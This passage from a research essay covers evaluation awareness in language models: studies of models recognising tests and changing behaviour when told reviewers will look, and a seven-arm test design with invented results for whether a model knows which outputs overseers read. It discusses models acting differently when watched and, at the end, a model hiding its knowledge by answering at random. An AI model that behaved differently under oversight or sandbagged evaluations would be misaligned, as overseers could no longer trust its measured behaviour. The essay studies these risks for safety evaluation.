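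Montoya and colleagues, who regenerated reasoning in the same way, also checked the models' internal activity. Linear probes trained on prompts unrelated to coding could still separate tests from real use after the remarks were gone, with an AUROC of 0.81 for one model's responses and 0.71 for the other's. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that strengthening an internal signal associated with recognising the situation made a specially trained model behave more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in remarks about them.

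Models without such training can also respond to an evaluation without mentioning it in their reasoning. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that when a prompt included a statement that safety researchers would review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen 3 235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison. As in peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2, though, the relevant fact was already in the prompt.

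Reasoning seems to help models recognise tests when nobody tells them they are being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models. Each was told it was helping a real user. The reasoning versions classed the conversation as an evaluation 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points more often. They pointed out features such as an "unusually structured specification", which the other versions explained away as something a user might plausibly write. However, the versions also differed in training, so reasoning during the episode may not account for the whole difference.

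Figures from Donnelly and colleagues suggest the same thing. The original Qwen 3.5 27B wrote that somebody might be evaluating it in 14% of its responses to HarmBench. The copy trained to add a section sign instead never added one on HarmBench without help from its instructions. Perhaps the original recognised those tests only by reasoning about them. But training had also rewarded the copy for using the sign in particular cases, and few of those may have resembled the HarmBench tests.

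### How a model's first trial differs from an animal's

A language model has more opportunity to learn within a single trial than a chimpanzee has between seeing two trainers and choosing one. The model can write thousands of words before it answers, and an agent can also open files, run programs and search the web. If a tester scores only the first answer, the model cannot have learned from the tester's feedback, but it may have learned a great deal from what it found before answering. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a list of known benchmarks during a single question before it identified the right one.

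Reasoning that brings in no new facts is harder to classify. A model may decide after a page of reasoning that a request looks artificial, using only the prompt and what it learned in training. It had the relevant knowledge at the start but had not yet reached the conclusion. The immediate answers that Fornasiere and colleagues recorded are a better measure of what a model has available immediately, but they will miss anything it can only work out in steps.

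Some signs of recognition do appear before the reasoning starts. In an experiment on the open model Kimi K2.5, a researcher calculated how likely the model was to begin its reasoning with "This is clearly a test". This probability separated prompts in a safety benchmark from real users' requests with an AUROC of 0.83. The benchmark's prompts also differed from the users' requests in subject matter, so the model may have been responding to the topic.

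A first trial is also less novel to a language model than to an animal, since the model may have seen the test in training. New questions prevent it from recalling the old ones, but it may still have learned the format or the idea behind the test, as models did when Deckenbach and colleagues trained them on descriptions of test design.

A model may recognise even a small detail of a test. Some published alignment tests ask the model to reason inside a particular tag, and researchers have long suspected that models learn to associate this tag with tests. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that the tag slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable models it covers. A tester who reused the tag in an otherwise original test would give those models a cue they had probably seen before.

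Fresh episodes also do less to solve the shortage of data than they appear to. Asking the same first question a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that question, but little information about how it would answer others. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 10 questions, the standard error of its average would be about 9.5 points, however often the tester repeated them. With 100 questions, it would be 3 points. Fornasiere and colleagues used at least 2,000 sentences and 20 versions of the prompt. They also repeated their experiments with newly generated sentences, in case the models had memorised the originals, and got much the same results.

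## A worked test design that separates the explanations

None of the studies described so far combined all of these controls in a single test of situational awareness. The design below combines them to test whether a model understands which of its outputs overseers will review. The design is an illustration with invented results.

Each question describes two outputs that the model is about to produce at work. For example, in one case a safety filter has flagged the customer's message and put the conversation in a queue. In the other, the conversation is routine and the system deletes it overnight. The tester asks which output the people responsible for the model would hear about first if both contained the same mistake. For the answer key to be correct, the tester needs people who actually read one output in each pair and not the other.

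A high score could have four explanations. The model may have learned in training how developers oversee models, which would be prior understanding. It may have learned only a surface association, such as one between the word "flagged" and people checking things. It may have inferred the answer from details in the test, since a realistic prompt will include some, such as a staff rota, that would help even a reader who knew nothing about AI oversight. Or it may have learned a rule from feedback.

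### The seven arms

The design has seven arms, or versions of the procedure. In the first, the model answers one question per fresh episode, immediately and without feedback. In the second, it gets the same questions but can reason before it answers.

Two arms use sessions of 20 questions, with each session run as a single episode. The model answers immediately, and the tester marks each answer before asking the next question. In one arm the tester marks accurately, and in the other the tester flips every mark, so right answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked right. The prompt doesn't mention that more questions will follow, so the first question of a session is identical to a question asked alone.

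The fifth arm returns to single questions and immediate answers but replaces the cues. One output is now part of a random sample that a team grades on Fridays, and the other goes to a customer whose contract forbids the developer from keeping records. As in Heyes's transfer trials, the old and new cues should have only the underlying concept in common.

In the sixth arm, the two outputs differ only in a tag, a random string of six letters. One tag means that overseers will read the output. The model can know this only from documents the tester fine-tuned it on. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the tester can let the model reason before answering. Half of the fine-tuned copies learn the opposite meanings, so a preference for one string would cancel out across the copies, as in the goggles design.

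*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) used random six-character tags because a real word would have brought a meaning from earlier training. The tags marked definitions as reliable or unreliable, and each definition linked an invented alias to a famous person. After fine-tuning, a small open model absorbed new definitions better if they had the reliable tag, so it had learned something about what the tags meant. But the model did very poorly when the person's name came before the alias. Documents for the oversight test should therefore give the tag before its meaning, because the model will need to recall the fact in that order.

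The last arm replaces the model with a simple classifier, which might just count words. The classifier trains on some of the prompts with their right answers and predicts the answers to the rest. A large language model would be a poor classifier here because it might already have learned as much about oversight as the model being tested. In the tag arm, no classifier can beat 50% across the copies, because each prompt has opposite right answers for the two halves of the copies.

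The classifier can also catch accidental clues, especially if a language model wrote the prompts. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' requests as benchmark questions for Devbunova, it sometimes filled in an answer. After she removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that her probe classed as tests rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that every model can learn from feedback and has at most one other way of getting answers. "High" means well above 50%. Scores count the truly correct answers, even when the marks are flipped. A dagger means that at least one other explanation makes the same prediction.

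| Arm | Prior understanding | Surface association | Inference from stated facts | Rule from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, immediate answer | High † | High † | Chance † | Chance † |
| One question, with reasoning | High † | High † | High † | Chance |
| 20 questions, true feedback | High from the start † | High from the start † | Chance, then rising † | Chance, then rising † |
| 20 questions, flipped feedback | High, then falling † | High, then falling † | Chance, then falling † | Chance, then falling † |
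| New cues, immediate answer | High | Chance † | Chance † | Chance † |
| Arbitrary tag, with reasoning | High | Chance † | Chance † | Chance † |
| Classifier given only the prompt | High or chance † | High † | High or chance † | High † |

Only three of the 28 predictions are unique to one explanation, so the tester has to combine results from different arms. For example, none of surface association's predictions is unique, but it is the only explanation that predicts both a high starting score and a sharp drop when the cues change. The reasoning arm is the only one that clearly separates inference from a rule learned through feedback.

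A model may also understand oversight but need to reason before it can apply what it knows. It would score at chance when it had to answer immediately and do well when it could reason, as would a model that inferred everything from the prompt. The tag arm would separate the two, because its prompts contain nothing to infer from.

The classifier's score is useful mainly when it is low. A surface association or a rule learned from feedback must depend on some feature of the prompts, and a classifier with enough examples should find that feature if it is simple. A high score doesn't show that the model relied on the feature the classifier used.

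Real results will often be mixed. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right with the original cues and 132 of 200 with the new ones. After the usual correction for guessing, it knew 60% of the answers in the first set and 32% in the second. It evidently relied on the original cues for part of its score, but some of its ability carried over to the new ones. Alternatively, the second set may have been harder, which the tester could check by giving both sets to people who work in AI oversight.

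Without access to the training text, a tester also can't be sure that the "new" cues are new to the model. The tester can only take the first set of cues from published tests, invent the second, and hope that the model hasn't already seen both sets.

### Ability on entry and learning during the session

For the 20-question sessions, let *p*ₜ be the model's chance of answering question *t* correctly. The tester fits the curve

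logit(*p*ₜ) = *a* + *b*(*t* − 1),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. On the first question the last term is zero, so *a* measures ability on entry, and *b* measures how much the model learns per question. A model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.12 starts at 50% and reaches 91% on question 20. One with *a* = 1.39 and *b* = 0 stays at 80% throughout. These are roughly the patterns of models A and B from the beginning.

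With flipped feedback, *b* should be negative. If *b* is −0.12, a model that started at 80% accuracy will stay above chance until about question 13, while one that started at 50% will fall below chance after the first mark. The delay is a sign of a prior expectation, as is Qwen 3 32B's difficulty with the flipped names for dropout and noise.

Education researchers fit the same kind of curve to students' practice records. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) re-examined the well-known finding that students differ greatly in what they know at first but learn at very similar rates. They refitted the curve to 26 of the original 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in initial knowledge stayed about the same, but the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%. Real learning curves are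 rarely straight on this scale, so the estimated slope depends on which stretch of practice is fitted. Every session in the oversight test has the same length, which helps, but the tester should still check whether *b* changes when the fit includes only the first ten questions.

For language models, *a* can be misleading too. Suppose a model guesses on the first question and learns the rule as soon as that answer is marked, much as Harlow's practised monkeys did, so that it scores 50% on question 1 and 95% on all the others. The 19 later questions dominate the fit, so the estimate of the model's ability on entry is about 85%. A tester who reported only the fitted *a* would credit the model with knowledge it gained after the first question. The actual score on that question should therefore take priority, and the curve should be used to describe what happened next.

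Averaging can also make sudden learning look gradual. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that this has happened often in animal research, where individuals improve in steps at different times and the group average rises smoothly. If a model jumped from guessing to perfect accuracy at a random point in each session, its average over 200 sessions would climb steadily from 50% towards 100%. Individual sessions are therefore worth examining too, though one session of two-choice answers is too noisy to show exactly when a jump happened.

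Moore and Kuchibhotla also describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and not after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better when no reward was available than when one was. Rewards had apparently led them to act in ways that hid what they knew. Marks could have a similar effect on a language model, for example if it tested the marking by giving an answer it thought was wrong. Leaving a few questions unmarked in each session wouldn't prevent this unless the model knew which ones they were, so the tester would have to announce them beforehand.

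### Two hundred answers and two hundred questions

Suppose two models each go through 200 fresh sessions, and every session opens with a different question. One model gets 100 of the opening questions right, and the other gets 160. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error of such a score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. The formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the fraction of questions answered correctly and *n* is the number of questions. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for 100 out of 200 and about 2.8 for 160 out of 200. The models differ by 30 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

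Error bars based on the normal curve do well enough here, although *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that they are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. For 160 out of 200, the normal-curve 95% interval is 74.5% to 85.5%, and the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, is 73.9% to 85.0%.

Both calculations depend on the 200 questions being different. If a tester instead got 200 answers by asking 20 questions ten times each, a model that wrongly believes nobody reads the Friday sample would probably give the same wrong answer in most of the ten runs, and the later runs would add little information. Miller points out that repeated answers to one question are not independent, so treating them as independent gives the wrong standard error.

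Take again a model whose accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, this time around an average of 80%:

| How the tester gets 200 answers | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 2.8 points |
| 20 questions, ten times each | 7.0 points |
| 1 question, 200 times | 30 points |

Survey researchers express the loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. In the example *ρ* is about 0.56, so asking each question ten times gives a design effect of about 6.1, and the 200 answers are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. Related questions cause the same problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once he allowed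 for the grouping.

For immediate answers, Miller recommends recording the probability the model gives to the right answer, where the developer makes it available. This removes the randomness of sampling each answer and would cut the standard error for 200 questions from 2.8 points to 2.1, with no extra runs. He advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely answer. That would turn a 60% preference into certainty and could change the average.

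The answers within a session are related too, because they share a context. A lucky early insight can improve everything that follows, so 200 sessions do not provide 4,000 independent answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles groups of related answers by giving each group its own starting level, and *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), another study of students, adds terms for the difficulty of the exercises. The same approach here would give

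logit(*p*) = *a* + *b*(*t* − 1) + *u* + *v*,

where *u* is an adjustment for the session and *v* one for the question. Alternatively, the tester could estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole sessions at random from the data, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does with groups of related answers.

Two hundred questions are plenty to tell 80% accuracy from 50%, but too few to measure partial transfer. If a model's accuracy really fell from 80% to 70% with new cues, the tester would need about 290 questions in each arm for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

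### Hiding earlier questions

Another way to limit learning between trials is to delete earlier trials from the context. The benchmark *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) does this with agents that make decisions under a hidden rule, such as when to reroute a factory's orders. Each episode has 12 batches of eight cases, with four possible actions per case. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without warning.

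When an agent finishes a batch, the system deletes the cases, the agent's choices and the messages in which it worked them out, leaving only a list of what each choice earned. The agent can still investigate the rule by making up cases and seeing what every action would earn, and those results stay in the context.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version without the deletions. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, seven models scored 10.3 points higher on average when they could see their history (p = 0.031). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 52.9 to 70.3, and GPT-6 Sol from 61.9 to 66.6. Only Qwen3.8-27B scored lower, by 3.9 points. With the history, it made up 17 cases of its own per episode instead of 42, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it trusted old evidence after the rule had changed.

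The average gain indicates that models learn from earlier trials when they can reread them, and that deletion removes some of the benefit. In the oversight test, the tester could delete each question and answer but leave the mark, so that the model could no longer work out which features went with which answers.

With only two options, however, even the marks alone give the model information. A model that understood oversight and saw "wrong" eight times in a row could conclude, without remembering any of the questions, that the marks were flipped, and start giving the opposite answers. Deleting the marks as well would make every question a fresh episode, as in the first arm.

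### What the arms cost and what they leave open

Most of the effort in the single-question arms is in writing the questions and making their answers true. The sessions can reuse the same questions, but each question adds to the context, so by question 20 the context contains the text of all 20.

| Arm | Answers from the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One question, immediate answer | 200 | Writing 200 questions and arranging real reviews |
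| One question, with reasoning | 200 | Long reasoning before each answer |
| 20 questions, true feedback | 4,000 | Processing 42,000 questions' worth of text, unless the system stores earlier work |
| 20 questions, flipped feedback | 4,000 | The same again |
| New cues | 200 | A second set of questions and reviews |
| Arbitrary tag | 200 per copy | Thousands of documents and at least two fine-tuned copies |
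| Classifier | None | Very little computing, but possibly extra labelled prompts |

The tag arm is by far the most demanding, and outsiders can run it only on models they can fine-tune. Donnelly and colleagues built their documents from 11 key facts. For each fact, they generated 75 types of document, with 40 ideas per type and between one and ten documents per idea. At the same rate, a single fact about tags would take about 16,500 documents. The tester can't just repeat one description, because Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 learned to act on descriptions only when it had seen them in many different wordings. The documents for the opposite copies take almost no extra work, since the tester only has to swap the two strings.

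Two copies are the minimum, and more would be better, because fine-tuning can turn out differently each time and 200 answers from one copy are mostly evidence about that copy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their main experiment 20 times for this reason, but their model was far smaller than the ones whose awareness worries safety evaluators.

A failure in the tag arm would be hard to interpret because the fine-tuning may not have taught the fact, or may have taught it in a form the model could recite but not use, as happened in the early attempts to change o3's beliefs about its grader. Asking each copy what the tags mean would help distinguish these cases. Neither case would show that the original model did not understand oversight.

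Success would also be open to dispute, because fine-tuning could itself create a surface association between the tag and words about checking. The tester can make this less likely by splitting the fact in two. Some documents would say that outputs with the tag go to a team with an invented name, and others that this team looks for mistakes in AI models' work. The model would have to combine these facts, as GPT-3 had to combine the facts about Latent and Pangolin, so success would be more convincing but also less likely.

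A model could pass every arm without applying the knowledge to itself. It could answer the questions from general knowledge of how workplaces check things, without recognising that the outputs were its own. A researcher could test this by stating in the documents that the meanings of the two tags are reversed for another developer's model. A copy that knew which model it was without a reminder in the prompt should then follow the meaning that applied to it.

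The test also measures only a model's answers, so it can't show whether the model acts on what it knows. A model may know which outputs people will read and still work equally carefully on all of them. To check, the tester would have to compare the work itself, for example by giving a tagged copy the same tasks under each tag and counting the shortcuts it took.

The design also cannot detect a model that hides what it knows. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes recognised a planted reason to do badly as a test of its honesty, and a more capable model might see why its developers would want to know whether it can tell when they are watching. If it then answered at random, it would score about 50% in every arm it recognised, the same as a model that knew nothing about oversight.
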